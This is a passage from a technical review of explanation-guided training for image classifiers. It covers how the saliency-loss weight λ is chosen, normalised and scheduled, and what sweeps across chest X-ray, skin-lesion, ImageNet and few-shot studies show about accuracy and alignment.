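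The number of training runs grows quickly. Sauter and colleagues count 480 guided configurations in the study of Rao and colleagues and could repeat only 18 of them. Where the original paper listed several weights without naming the best, they used the middle one. Faruqui and Dubey trained four networks at eleven values of λ, including 0, but ran each of the 44 configurations only once, so small differences between neighbouring values of λ could be random.

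### When few images have masks

If only 1% of the images have masks and the program sums or averages over all images, the explanation loss is on average a hundredth of what it would be with full annotation. Rao and colleagues compensate by increasing λ. For the energy loss they use 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5, which are 100 times their usual values, and they apply the same factor to a version of Waterbirds in which 1% of the images have masks. For L1 they use 0.01, 0.1 and 1, which are 10, 20 and 100 times the usual values. They list only one set of these weights, although they tested with masks for both 1% and 10% of the images. At 10%, a factor of ten would be enough to preserve the balance.

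The factor of 100 restores the explanation loss's average contribution, but training still proceeds differently. When 1% of images have masks and each batch holds 64 images, about 53% of batches contain no masks. In the others, each masked image has 100 times its former influence. In the smaller of the two photo collections, 1% is 25 images, so the whole explanation loss depends on the same 25 images in every pass through the data.

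Faruqui and Dubey avoid the need for a correction by averaging only over images that have a box for the finding in question. The explanation loss then keeps its size as long as the batch contains at least one box. They average within each finding first and then across findings, so that common findings don't dominate, but this can give rare examples a large influence. If a batch contains nine boxed images of one finding and one of another, the single image counts as much as the nine together.

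### Normalising the map

Dividing a map by its largest value makes the loss independent of the scale of the network's scores. If every class score doubles, so does every value in a Grad-CAM map, and a squared penalty on the raw map quadruples. Training on the raw map could therefore lower the penalty by shrinking the scores, without moving any saliency off the background. Normalisation prevents this and makes it easier to reuse a λ with another network. The energy score doesn't need normalisation because the scale cancels in the fraction.

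But normalisation also lets RRR* fall without any reduction in the raw saliency on the background. In the 7-by-7 example, suppose one bright cell inside the mask rises from 1 to 2 and nothing else changes. Dividing by the new maximum lowers the outside cells from 0.5 to 0.25, and RRR* falls from 2.5 to 0.625. The energy score rises only from 0.545 to 0.583. The L1 loss stays at 0.224, because the outside cells move closer to the mask values while five of the bright cells inside move away from them.

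Faint maps are another difficulty because the same λ produces a larger gradient for them. When a raw map is half as strong, a given change in one of its cells has twice the effect on the normalised map. Faruqui and Dubey add 0.00000001 to the denominator, which prevents division by zero but leaves this effect in place for any map that isn't almost exactly flat.

They also discard normalised values below 0.5 before they compute the share outside the box. In the example, the outside cells are exactly 0.5, so they count and the loss is 0.455. At 0.49 they would be discarded and the loss would be zero. Background saliency slightly below half the maximum therefore adds nothing to the loss, however large λ is.

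Some researchers who use normalised maps don't tune the weight. In *Divisive Decisions*, Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025) give a weight of 0.5 to both the classification loss and the average squared gap between the network's map and a human one. Only the ratio of the weights affects the trade-off between the two terms, so this is equivalent to λ = 1 with both terms halved. In the 7-by-7 example, the squared gap would be 0.173.

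They also tested losses with a third term, for the map of the incorrect class, and gave all three terms a weight of 0.3. Together, the two saliency terms have twice the weight of the classification term, and each term contributes 40% less to a training step than it would with a weight of 0.5 at the same learning rate. These changes in weight may partly explain the differences in results between their methods.

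### Balancing the terms automatically

Several methods from multi-task learning, in which one network learns several tasks at once, adjust the weights during training. *GradNorm* (Chen, Badrinarayanan and colleagues, 2017) adjusts them so that the gradients of the weighted losses have similar lengths. According to the survey *Multi-Task Learning for Dense Prediction Tasks* (2020), the method compares each length with the average over all tasks and is also meant to keep the tasks learning at the same pace. GradNorm requires a separate gradient calculation for each loss, which adds to the already heavy computation of differentiating a saliency map.

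In guided training, making the lengths equal means choosing λ so that λh is as long as g, where g and h are the gradients of the classification loss and the explanation loss. In the earlier example with g = (2, 0) and h = (−1, 1), the lengths are 2 and 1.41, so λ is 1.41. This is between 1 and 2, the range in which both losses fall. In general, if two gradients are equally long and don't point in exactly opposite directions, a small enough descent step along their sum lowers both losses. The choice between −0.545 and 0.455 also no longer matters, because both versions of the energy loss have the same gradient.

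Uncertainty weighting instead gives each loss Lᵢ a trainable number σᵢ, which stands for the noise in that task, and minimises

total loss = Σᵢ [ Lᵢ / (2σᵢ²) + log σᵢ ]

The logarithm stops training from making every σ very large. For a fixed Lᵢ, the best σᵢ² equals Lᵢ, so the weight on each loss is 1/(2Lᵢ) and every weighted loss comes to one half. This amounts to matching the size of the terms continuously, with

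λ = classification loss / explanation loss

For the network with a classification loss of 0.105 and an explanation loss of 0.33, λ would be 0.32. If the classification loss then fell to 0.01 and the map stayed the same, λ would fall to 0.03. The constraint would weaken as the network learned its training labels, even if it had learned them from the background. The method also fails with the negative form of the energy loss, because the total can fall without limit as σ approaches zero, but using the share outside the mask instead avoids this.

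Chen and colleagues report that GradNorm matches or beats an exhaustive grid search. They stress that it saves computation, because the number of combinations in a grid multiplies with every added task. Guided training usually has only two losses and one ratio to search, so the saving is smaller. Later, *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* found that automatic methods did not improve on well-tuned fixed weights. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* found that adding up the losses, with standard regularisation, matched or beat more complicated methods. Neither paper tested saliency losses.

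Recent work sets the weights by hand, and no paper from 2025 or 2026 appears to use GradNorm or uncertainty weighting with a saliency loss. Faruqui and Dubey multiply the explanation loss by a fixed coefficient in both their earlier paper on chest X-rays and the later one. In *From Attribution to Action*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) train a second network to produce the masks and use four fixed weights, one of them for the explanation loss. Testing every combination of five values per weight would take 625 training runs, so automatic balancing might be more useful there.

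As in the linear example, the best value of λ depends on how often the link between background and label will reverse. The training gradients contain no information about that, so even a method that balanced them perfectly would not determine the best λ.

### Capping the loss of accuracy

Instead of choosing an exchange rate, a user can state how much classification performance to give up:

minimise the explanation loss, subject to classification loss ≤ c

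A standard way to solve such a problem is to minimise the explanation loss plus μ times the classification loss and to adjust μ after every step:

new μ = max(0, μ + ρ (classification loss − c))

Here ρ is a small step size. μ rises when the classification loss exceeds the cap c, which gives classification more weight, and falls when the loss is below c. Minimising this sum is equivalent to using λ = 1/μ, so the program searches for λ during training.

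In the linear example, the unguided error is 0.26. Capping the error at 0.30 lowers the background coefficient from 0.5 to 0.3, which corresponds to λ = 0.67. Multiplying the explanation loss by 1,024 would shrink λ by the same factor and leave the solution unchanged. The cap is therefore easier to interpret, since it is the highest error allowed, whereas the value of λ depends on how the explanation loss is scaled.

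A cap on the classification loss can also pick out networks that no λ selects. Among the networks in the earlier table with a classification loss of at most 0.30, B has the lowest explanation loss. Adjusting μ alone would not find B, because every weighted sum is lowest for A or C, and training would tend to swing between those two. Adding a penalty on the squared excess over the cap can solve this. The explanation loss plus 50 times the squared excess is 0.60 for both A and C, and 0.40 for B.

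Rao and colleagues apply a similar rule after training to choose which networks' maps to show. They pick the network with the highest energy score among the networks whose F1 score has dropped by at most 5 percentage points. The F1 score combines the share of predicted labels that are correct with the share of true labels that the network finds. They leave it to the user to decide the best balance in practice.

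During training, the cap has to apply to the classification loss, since accuracy changes in jumps and has no useful gradient. A large network can bring its training loss close to zero with or without guidance, so a cap on that loss may never take effect. Measuring the loss on held-out images avoids this, but those images usually contain the same shortcut, so the cap then keeps the model relying on it. In the linear example, the cap of 0.30 leaves an error of 0.90 after the background's link to the label reverses, compared with 0.51 for a model that ignores the background. Measuring the loss on images without the shortcut would avoid this, but anyone with enough of those images could also use them to choose λ directly.

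## What happens to accuracy and alignment as the weight grows

Researchers can trace the effect of λ with a sweep, training the same network at a series of weights. In the linear example, error and background use both changed gradually. In their October 2026 study of 14 chest X-ray findings, Faruqui and Dubey trained four deep networks at weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. But in these networks, most of the gain in alignment had already appeared at 0.1, and classification performance changed little over the rest of the range.

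### Alignment rises early and then levels off

The table gives the energy score on 1,500 test X-rays, averaged over 1,561 pairs of an image and a finding present in it.

| Network | λ = 0 | λ = 0.1 | Best of all weights | λ = 1 | Share of the best gain reached at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B1 | 0.140 | 0.553 | 0.626 | 0.625 | 85% |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.052 | 0.433 | 0.562 | 0.551 | 75% |
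| ViT-B/32 | 0.060 | 0.422 | 0.552 | 0.403 | 74% |
| Swin-B | 0.095 | 0.446 | 0.570 | 0.570 | 74% |

After the first step, Swin-B improved fairly smoothly, while ViT-B/32 went up and down across the whole range. EfficientNet-B1 scored highest, perhaps partly because it was the only model trained with the full gradient calculation.

The grid has no points between 0 and 0.1, and the steep part of the curve lies entirely in that range. A weight of 0.01 might have nearly as much effect as 0.1, or almost none. Finding the weakest constraint that still changes the explanation map would require testing smaller weights.

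The scores level off at around 0.6, well short of 1, and at least two features of the set-up help explain why. Faint saliency outside the box lowers the energy score but adds nothing to the explanation loss, which leaves out saliency below half the map's maximum. Small boxes also limit the score. If a box covers a quarter of one Grad-CAM cell, a map that highlights only that cell has at most a quarter of its saliency inside the box. In Faruqui and Dubey's examples, guidance helped least with pulmonary fibrosis and pleural thickening, where the boxes are far smaller than a cell.

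### Classification changes much less

The main measure of classification is micro-F1, the F1 score calculated over all 14 findings together. Across the ten guided settings, it varied by about 0.02 to 0.04 for each network. Between λ = 0 and λ = 1, it went from 0.690 to 0.692 for EfficientNet-B1, from 0.617 to 0.654 for ViT-B/16, from 0.632 to 0.618 for ViT-B/32 and from 0.683 to 0.699 for Swin-B. Micro-F1 usually depended more on the network than on λ.

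Accuracy is a poor measure of performance on this test set. An image counts as correct only if all 14 answers are right, and 1,060 of the 1,500 images have none of the findings. A program that never reported a finding would therefore score 70.7%. The unguided ViT-B/16 scored 71.5% and the guided one 73.6%.

The clearest drop is for ViT-B/32 at λ = 1. Guidance lowered its precision, the share of reported findings that are real, from 0.675 to 0.561, but raised its recall, the share of real findings that it reports, from 0.594 to 0.688. For every 100 real findings, the unguided network reported about 88 findings, correct or not, and the guided one about 123. Mean average precision, which measures how well a network ranks images with a finding above images without it, was almost the same (0.535 with guidance and 0.539 without). So the guided network had mainly become more likely to report a finding,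 and a cut-off above the 0.5 used in the study might restore much of the lost precision.

The same network's energy score also fell, to 0.403, which is lower than at λ = 0.1. A trade-off between the two losses can't explain this. Suppose training always finds the network with the lowest total loss. Let C and E be the classification and explanation losses of the best network at λ₁, and C′ and E′ those of the best network at a larger weight λ₂. Each network is at least as good as the other at its own weight:

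C + λ₁E ≤ C′ + λ₁E′

C′ + λ₂E′ ≤ C + λ₂E

Adding the two lines and cancelling C and C′ leaves (λ₂ − λ₁)E′ ≤ (λ₂ − λ₁)E, so E′ can't be larger than E. With ideal training, increasing λ never increases the explanation loss on the training images. If alignment falls, training has stopped short of the minimum, the improvement hasn't carried over to new images, or the alignment score measures something other than the loss. For ViT-B/32, the choice of checkpoint may also have contributed, because Faruqui and Dubey kept the one with the best validation accuracy, regardless of its maps.

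### Accuracy across 224 models

Faruqui and Dubey's earlier study, from May 2026, varied the explanation loss as well as its weight. They trained a convolutional network, DenseNet-121, to detect one finding at a time, using equal numbers of X-rays with and without it. They trained 224 models, one for each combination of seven findings, eight training objectives and four weights (0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1). One objective was the classification loss alone, so 196 models had guidance, 49 at each weight.

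The seven guided objectives differ in the score from which Grad-CAM computes its map. Let z₁ be the network's raw score for "finding present" and z₀ its raw score for "finding absent". Three objectives use the difference z₁ − z₀, its absolute value or its square. Three more use the same forms of the difference between the two probabilities, and the last uses z₁ alone. The map from z₁ alone was weak and unstable, with low alignment on every measure. Faruqui and Dubey attribute this to the lack of contrast with the other class.

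Median accuracy stayed about the same at all four weights, while mean accuracy drifted down and the spread grew. This pattern arises when a stronger constraint has little effect on most models but greatly reduces the accuracy of a few. If 5 of the 49 models lost ten percentage points and the rest lost nothing, the mean would fall by about one point and the median might not change. A single model trained at a high weight therefore has a small chance of a large drop in accuracy, which the median does not reflect.

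The spread at each weight pools seven findings and seven objectives, so it is a poor guide to the risk for any one combination. Accuracy was least stable with the squared difference in probabilities, which may explain much of the widening. The lowest of the four weights is 0.25, already past the early jump in the later study. If DenseNet-121 behaves like the other networks, the May sweep covers only the flat part of the curve.

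### Coverage and precision

In the May study, the energy score rose steadily with λ, but annotation coverage fell. Coverage is the share of boxes in which the map marks at least 1% of the pixels as salient. An unguided network tends to have high coverage because a map that spreads over the whole chest overlaps nearly every box.

Energy score and coverage can diverge because the explanation loss penalises saliency outside the boxes but not missed boxes. Suppose an X-ray has two equally large boxes, one in each lung. A map that highlights only the left box has an energy score of 1 and an explanation loss of 0, but its coverage is one half. A map that highlights both boxes and some tissue between them has full coverage but a higher loss, so a larger λ favours the first map.

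Multiple boxes are common in these data. The later study's test set has 3,647 boxes for 1,561 image-finding pairs, an average of 2.3 per pair, partly because it pools the markings of several radiologists. Some boxes therefore mark the same spot, and missing one of two overlapping boxes may not matter clinically.

The trade-off was weaker in that later study. For EfficientNet-B1, coverage was fairly high without guidance and dipped slightly at some weights. For ViT-B/16, the energy score rose tenfold between λ = 0 and λ = 1, but coverage only rose from 0.539 to 0.548. For ViT-B/32, guidance raised coverage from 0.234 to 0.436. Guidance can improve both measures when the original map misses most of the findings. Once the map covers them, more guidance mostly removes saliency, including some that was on the findings.

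The energy score alone is a poor basis for choosing λ if the user wants the map to highlight every lesion. A term that rewards saliency in each box would address this directly, but it would require setting a second weight.

### A loss with no gradient

In the May study, top-saliency precision fell as λ rose, which doesn't fit the paper's definition of the explanation loss. Top-saliency precision is the share of the map's most salient half that lies inside the boxes, and the paper defines the loss as one minus this share. A larger λ gives the loss more weight, so precision should have risen.

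The second problem is that the printed formula leaves no usable gradient, so no choice of λ could affect training. The formula first converts the map to zeros and ones, with 1 for every cell in the top half, and this step removes the gradient just as the cut in intersection-over-union does. But the guided networks produced more concentrated maps than the unguided ones, so the program presumably didn't use the formula as printed.

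A likely candidate is a version that selects the top half but keeps the saliency values. It has a usable gradient, and it could also explain the first problem. Take a map of eight cells, two of them inside the box:

| | Saliency inside | Saliency outside | Share of the top four cells inside | Share of their saliency inside | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1, 0.9 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
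| After | 1, 0.1 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.65 |

The second map has a better energy score, and it would also have a better loss if training used the saliency values. But its top-saliency precision is half that of the first map, because one of the inside cells has fallen just below three faint cells outside. This metric always treats the top half of the cells as salient, however little saliency they contain. The October study trains on the saliency values and replaces the top half with a fixed cutoff at half the maximum. With that loss, both precision at the fixed cutoff and the energy score rose between λ = 0 and λ = 1 in all four networks.

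In an experiment on photographs of skin lesions, Kadir, Nunnari and Sonntag (2023, *Fine-tuning of explainable CNNs for skin lesion classification based on dermatologists' feedback*) use intersection-over-union to compare a thresholded Grad-CAM map with a mask. Their formula has no useful gradient either, although their maps did change.

### Training on the map alone

Kadir and colleagues tested both extremes of the weighting. They started from a network that could already distinguish melanoma, ordinary moles and benign keratosis (a harmless growth), and trained it further in three ways. One version used only the classification loss and one used only the explanation loss. The third used both, with a weight of 0.7 on the classification loss and 0.3 on the explanation loss, which corresponds to λ = 0.43.

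| | Classification loss only | Both losses | Explanation loss only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average sensitivity | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Accuracy | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Sensitivity for melanoma | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Sensitivity for ordinary moles | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| Sensitivity for benign keratosis | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Overlap with the mask | 0.106 | 0.127 | 0.18 |

Sensitivity is the share of a class that the network recognises, and the average counts the three classes equally. Compared with training on classification alone, the combined loss did not lower average sensitivity, while training on the map alone lowered it by four points. Training on the map alone gave the highest accuracy, however, and the combined loss gave accuracy ten points lower than classification alone.

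The network trained on the map alone reached an accuracy of about 0.76 while missing half of the melanomas, probably because most of the test images were ordinary moles. Ordinary moles made up 76% of the images before Kadir and colleagues copied those of the rarer classes to balance the data, and the accuracies fit a test set with roughly the original proportions. On such a test set, a program that called everything a mole would also score about 0.76. Whether the constraint appears harmless therefore depends heavily on which measure of performance a study reports.

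In the combined run, overlap rose by only 0.02, about a quarter of the rise from the explanation loss alone. Kadir and colleagues also fed the training images to the network in 20 successive portions. By the end, the order was similar, with sensitivities of 0.69, 0.70 and 0.67 and overlaps of 0.12, 0.14 and 0.19. Even the best overlap is low, so this experiment covers only low levels of alignment.

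### When the weight is too large

An earlier sweep raised the weight far enough for alignment to collapse. In *Consistent Explanations by Contrastive Learning*, Pillai, Abbasi Koohpayegani and colleagues (2021) used an explanation loss that needs no masks. The loss is lower when a picture's Grad-CAM map shifts or grows with the picture, and when the map differs from those of other pictures. They trained ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and used bounding boxes only to measure the result.

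| λ | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 69.76 | 66.97 | 66.90 | 65.14 | 66.37 | 65.89 |
| Energy score (%) | 54.47 | 56.18 | 61.97 | 66.19 | 65.83 | 52.60 |

Alignment rose up to λ = 0.5 and then fell below the unguided level at λ = 2. Pillai and colleagues suggest that a very large weight applies the loss to noisy maps, which harms both accuracy and consistency. The loss doesn't use masks, so it could also fall while alignment gets worse. In a separate test, they removed the comparison with other pictures from the loss, and the energy score dropped to 44.08%. A map spread evenly over the picture stays the same under any shift, so it satisfies the remaining part of the loss perfectly.

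Accuracy follows a different curve from the one in the chest X-ray studies. It falls by 2.8 percentage points at the smallest weight, where alignment has barely improved. Over the remaining weights, which span a factor of 200, it varies by only 1.8 points, with no clear trend. Turning the constraint on seems to lower accuracy by a roughly fixed amount, rather than one that grows with alignment, but some other difference between the guided and unguided runs could also explain the drop. Repeating the λ = 0.01 run would have helped distinguish these explanations, because a weight that small should give nearly the same network as λ = 0.

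### A peak with few training images

The sharpest curves come from few-shot learning, in which a network learns to classify from a handful of labelled examples. Uddin, Wang and Santosh (2025), in *Expert-Guided Explainable Few-Shot Learning for Medical Image Diagnosis*, used three examples for each of three classes in every training round. Their network averages the internal features of the examples in each class and assigns a new image to the class with the nearest average. These are its accuracies, in per cent, on two datasets:

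| λ | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour MRI | 77.09 | 80.67 | 83.61 | 81.94 | 74.35 | 54.78 | 52.41 |
| Chest X-rays | 50.65 | 55.42 | 73.29 | 72.18 | 69.75 | 64.83 | 64.26 |

Accuracy peaks at λ = 0.1 on both datasets. On the brain scans, it is below the unguided level from λ = 0.5 onward and has dropped 25 points by λ = 1. On the X-rays, accuracy is higher with guidance than without it at every weight tested. Uddin and colleagues show the explanation maps only as pictures, so readers can't tell from the sweep how much each weight improved alignment.

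Their explanation loss may contribute to the steep fall on the brain scans. It is one minus the Dice coefficient, which is twice the overlap between map and mask divided by the sum of their sizes. A map that lies entirely inside the mask but fills only a quarter of it has a Dice coefficient of 2 × 0.25 / (0.25 + 1) = 0.4, so its loss is 0.6. Faruqui and Dubey penalise the share of the map outside the mask, which would be zero in this case. The Dice loss keeps pushing the network to use the whole marked region, even if a small part of it is enough to identify the tumour.

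The exact shape of the peak is doubtful, especially for the X-rays. At λ = 0.1, X-ray accuracy was 67.26% after 10 passes of 30 training rounds and 54.47% after 15 passes of 20. Both schedules have 300 rounds, but their results differ by 13 points. The schedule therefore matters almost as much as doubling λ from 0.05 to 0.1, which changed accuracy by 18 points and produced the peak.

*Expert-Guided Explainable Few-Shot Learning with Active Sample Selection for Medical Image Analysis* (Wang, Uddin and Santosh, 2026) extended the sweep to X-rays of COVID-19 patients and again found the highest accuracy, 55.83%, at λ = 0.1. But the paper's main comparison, also at λ = 0.1 with three examples per class, reports a best result of 42.95% on those images. On the other chest X-rays, the sweep reports 73.29% and the main comparison 56.49%. Because these results differ by 13 and 17 points for apparently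 the same method, the agreement of three datasets on λ = 0.1 is weak evidence that it is a good weight elsewhere.

### What single runs can establish

Three patterns recur in these sweeps: an early rise in alignment, a long flat stretch, and a collapse at the largest weights. None of the sweeps included repeated runs at each weight, so how far these patterns can be trusted depends on how much results vary by chance.

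Two studies of brain scans give a rough idea of how much results vary when training is repeated. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, used the consistency loss of Pillai and colleagues at λ = 0.25 to train classifiers for three types of brain tumour. They divided 233 patients into five groups and tested on each group in turn. The energy score rose from 11.2% to 18.0%, with standard deviations of 1.6 and 2.7 points across the groups. Accuracy went from 93.6% to 94.9%, with standard deviations of 1.9 and 1.6 points, and Akter and colleagues decline to call this an improvement. Wang, Uddin and Santosh kept the images fixed and repeated training from five random starts. Accuracy was 89.2% without guidance and 91.6% with it, with standard deviations of 2.8 and 2.1 points.

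By this standard, the early rise is reliable. At λ = 0.1, the energy scores in the October study are 35 to 41 points above the unguided ones, more than ten times the larger of Akter and colleagues' two standard deviations. The rise also appears in all four networks and largely persists at higher weights, so it can't depend on one lucky run. However, it is measured on the Grad-CAM map that training targeted, so it doesn't show whether the network decides differently.

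The flat stretch is harder to interpret. If ten runs differ only by chance, the gap between the highest and lowest is on average about three standard deviations. Chance alone would therefore produce a range of 0.02 to 0.04 in micro-F1 if the standard deviation were roughly 0.007 to 0.013. The data are consistent with λ having no effect on classification, but also with a real loss of a point or so between λ = 0.1 and λ = 1. The best weight in a sweep is similarly uncertain, because the highest of ten such runs is on average 1.5 standard deviations above their mean, so its score overstates how well its λ performs.

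The May study happens to contain something close to repeated runs. With two classes, the difference between the probabilities depends only on the difference between the raw scores and increases with it. Using one instead of the other multiplies an image's Grad-CAM map by a single positive number, which normalisation then removes. The same is true of the absolute and squared differences. Each of the three probability-based objectives therefore trains the network in the same way as its raw-score counterpart, assuming exact arithmetic and no later layer that mixes information between images.

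Faruqui and Dubey nevertheless found consistently better alignment when they used raw scores instead of probabilities. They suggest this is because probabilities give weak gradients near 0 and 1. Weak gradients do make the unnormalised map fainter, but normalisation restores its strength unless the numbers become too small for the computer to represent accurately. The difference therefore probably comes from rounding errors or chance. Since two objectives that should be equivalent gave visibly different results, a difference of similar size between two values of λ would mean little.

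The evidence for the collapse is stronger in some experiments than in others. In the few-shot brain scans, it appears at two neighbouring weights, and the loss of more than 20 points is too large to be ordinary variation. In ViT-B/32 and the ImageNet sweep, it appears in only one run each, at the largest weight tested. The weight at which the collapse begins also depends on the units of the explanation loss, so λ = 1 isn't a general threshold.

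Small effects on accuracy would take many more runs to measure. If single runs have a standard deviation of two points, the difference in mean accuracy between two weights, with n runs at each, has a standard error of 2 × √(2/n) points. Reducing that to half a point, enough to distinguish a one-point loss from none, would take 32 runs at each weight, or 352 runs per network for all eleven weights. Comparing only λ = 0 with one or two candidate weights would take 64 or 96 runs per network.

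## Training in stages

The sweeps above kept λ constant within each run, but λ can change at any training step. Many researchers start with a warm-up, in which λ = 0 and the network trains on the classification loss alone, and add the explanation loss later.

### Why the explanation loss often starts late

An untrained network computes its class scores with random parameters, so its saliency maps are close to random too. In the earlier waterbird example, the filter for glossy surfaces had a weight of 0.5 and the filter for leaves had −0.5. Before training, the signs could as easily be reversed, and the map for "waterbird" would then highlight only the leaves. The energy loss can't correct this map. A small change in the leaf filter's weight makes the one remaining cell brighter or fainter, but all the saliency stays outside the mask, so the loss has no gradient. If both weights were negative,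 ReLU would set the whole map to zero. In either case, classification training has to change the network before the explanation loss can have any effect.

Pretraining the network on another photo collection solves part of the problem. The filters already respond to meaningful patterns, but the final layer for the new labels usually starts with random weights, so the first explanation maps are random mixtures of meaningful feature maps.

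In a larger map, some saliency usually falls on the bird by chance, so a hand-drawn mask pushes the network in a useful direction from the first step. There is more reason to wait when the target also comes from a network, because both the map and the target are unreliable at first. For example, *WISE* (2026) trains a small network to detect and map smoke from fires, using a larger network's Grad-CAM maps as the target. To stabilise training, the loss on the map starts after 10 epochs, or passes through the training images. The learning rate warms up during the same 10 epochs.

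### The shortcut may come first

During a warm-up, nothing discourages the network from using the background. If the background predicts every training label, the classification loss can approach zero before the network has learned much about birds, and the explanation loss then has to undo the network's reliance on the background.

If the first phase ends at a minimum, the classification gradient g is zero and the first guided update is −ηλh, which follows only the explanation loss whatever the value of λ. As the network uses the background less, its probability for the correct label falls and g grows again. Reducing the classification loss then strengthens any feature that restores this probability, which could be the bird or background information that the filters carry into cells inside the mask.

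The linear example illustrates how much the order of training matters. The unguided model had a background coefficient β of 0.5, and the best value at λ = 1 is 0.25. With a learning rate of 0.01, each step removes 4% of the remaining distance to 0.25. After 50 guided steps, β is 0.28 if the model starts from the unguided solution and 0.22 if it starts from β = 0. After a few hundred steps, β is 0.25 in both cases. In this model, starting guidance late leaves extra reliance on the background only if training ends too soon. A deep network has many minima, so its early training could have a lasting effect.

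### Joint training and later fine-tuning

Rao and colleagues use both orders, but on different datasets. On PASCAL VOC, the smaller of their two photo collections, they train a pretrained network on classification for 300 epochs and then on both losses for 50. On the larger collection, MS COCO, the two phases last 60 and 10 epochs. On Waterbirds, they train a pretrained network on both losses from the start, for 350 epochs. In their version of Waterbirds, every training bird appears on its usual background, so training on classification alone would not push the network to use the bird rather than the background. Because the datasets differ, the results can't be used to tell which order works better.

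Trying several values of the weight λ takes fewer epochs when fine-tuning a finished classifier, since every run can start from the same network. Testing three values on PASCAL VOC takes 300 + 3 × 50 = 450 epochs, whereas three joint runs of 350 epochs take 1,050. The saving in time is even larger because epochs with a saliency loss are slower.

But a fine-tuned network has also had more training than the classifier it started from, and extra training can improve the saliency map by itself. Nguyen, Oberföll and Färber (2020) observed this in *Right for the Right Reasons: Making Image Classification Intuitively Explainable*. They adapted a pretrained VGG16 network to 3,000 pictures of dogs and cats by training only the output layer for 10 epochs, then the last two blocks of convolutional layers for another 10, still on classification alone. Accuracy stayed the same in the second stage, but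 the share of the saliency map on the animal rose. It ended clearly higher than when they used the extra epochs to train only the dense layers at the end of the network.

A fair test of the explanation loss therefore needs a control network that gets the same extra training with λ = 0. The extra training might have a smaller effect on Rao and colleagues' classifiers, which had already trained for up to 300 epochs. Nguyen and colleagues kept the convolutional layers fixed during the first phase, so those layers still had to adapt to the new images.

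### Alternating with a network that draws the masks

ALIGN, the method of Hong and colleagues, uses a second network, called the masker, to produce the masks. The classifier first trains alone for 200 iterations. For the next 100, training alternates between the two networks, starting with the masker, and updates one while the other stays fixed.

The masker's main loss is low when the classifier assigns the correct label a high probability given only the region inside the mask, and a low probability given only the rest of the picture. Two further terms favour small, smooth masks. The classifier then learns both to predict the label and to match its Grad-CAM map to the mask.

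Hong and colleagues say the warm-up avoids a cold start, in which unstable masks would disturb a classifier that has not yet learned to make reliable predictions. The warm-up loss already constrains the maps, though, through a term that favours small amounts of saliency and requires the map of two blended pictures to match the blend of their separate maps.

The warm-up is risky here because the masker learns from the classifier. Suppose the classifier has learned to recognise waterbirds by the water. It gives "waterbird" a high probability when the water is kept and a low one when the water is removed, so the masker's loss favours a mask that selects the water. The explanation loss would then reward the classifier for relying on the water. A learned mask could therefore reinforce a shortcut that a hand-drawn mask would discourage. ALIGN was more accurate than an ordinary classifier on six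 of eight datasets, but Hong and colleagues didn't vary the length of the warm-up, so its contribution is unknown.

### Learning from the classifier's own maps

*IMPACTX* (Apicella, Giugliano and colleagues, 2025) describes a single-stage and a two-stage version of the same method. One branch of the network extracts features for classification, and the other learns to predict a saliency map. A final classifier uses both the features and the second branch's internal encoding of the map. The target map comes from SHAP, a method that estimates how much each region contributes by hiding different combinations of regions. The explanation loss is the mean squared difference between the predicted map and the SHAP map. The method uses no human annotations of the explanations, so it trains the network to reproduce a classifier's explanation rather than to correct it.

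In the single-stage version, all parts train together and the program recomputes the SHAP maps as training proceeds. Ideally, better classification leads to better maps, which then help classification. But the early maps may mean very little, since the parameters start at random values. Recomputing the maps also takes a lot of computation. In the two-stage version, the program trains an ordinary classifier first and computes each map once. It then freezes the feature extractor and trains the remaining parts.

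If the single-stage version recomputed every SHAP map after each epoch, the maps would require about 2,000 times as many network evaluations as the training itself. Apicella and colleagues allow 2,000 evaluations per map, so one set of maps for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, takes up to 100 million evaluations. An ordinary epoch needs only 50,000.

They therefore tested only the two-stage version and left the comparison to future work. Accuracy rose in all nine combinations of three networks and three datasets, by 0.24 to 4.72 percentage points. The baseline was the ordinary classifier, without the second branch or second training stage, so added capacity and longer training could explain some of the gain. Freezing the feature extractor also limits what the second stage can correct. If the extractor has learned little about birds, the second branch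 has to supply the missing features, yet it is trained to match a map of the classifier that relied on the background.

### Correction after human feedback

A person can object to a saliency map only after seeing one, so interactive methods such as that of Schramowski and colleagues have to start with a trained classifier. One round of correction may not be enough. In the toy experiment of Ross and colleagues, a network trained not to use the corner rule learned the top-middle rule instead. If the second rule had also been a shortcut, a user would have discovered it only in the maps from the second round. Each round requires new maps, new marks and more training.

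In *Distance-Aware eXplanation Based Learning*, Hagos, Belton and colleagues (2023) tested a single round, using stored masks instead of users. They added small patches to the corners of training pictures and left the test pictures clean. Their explanation loss grows with the distance between the object's centre and any saliency on the patch. Further training with this loss raised test accuracy from 86.2% to 90.4% on pictures of clothing, from 78.9% to 84.3% on CIFAR-10, and from 84.5% to 93.8% on photographs of trains and zebras. With the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues, accuracy on the trains and zebras reached only 85.3%.

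These gains may not show that a network can unlearn a shortcut. According to the paper, the patches had random brightness and sat in random corners. If so, they did not predict the label, and the network had no shortcut to unlearn. The extra training may also have caused the gains. On the trains and zebras, it took 20 epochs of about 15 minutes each, or five hours, and the unrefined network had no equivalent training.

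The paper also lists several rival methods that score below the unrefined network on the clothing pictures, with HINT 28 points lower. The HINT figure matches the one from Friedrich and colleagues, whose own unguided network scored about as low. The gap is therefore probably due to different networks rather than to late correction reducing accuracy.

### Narrowing the target region

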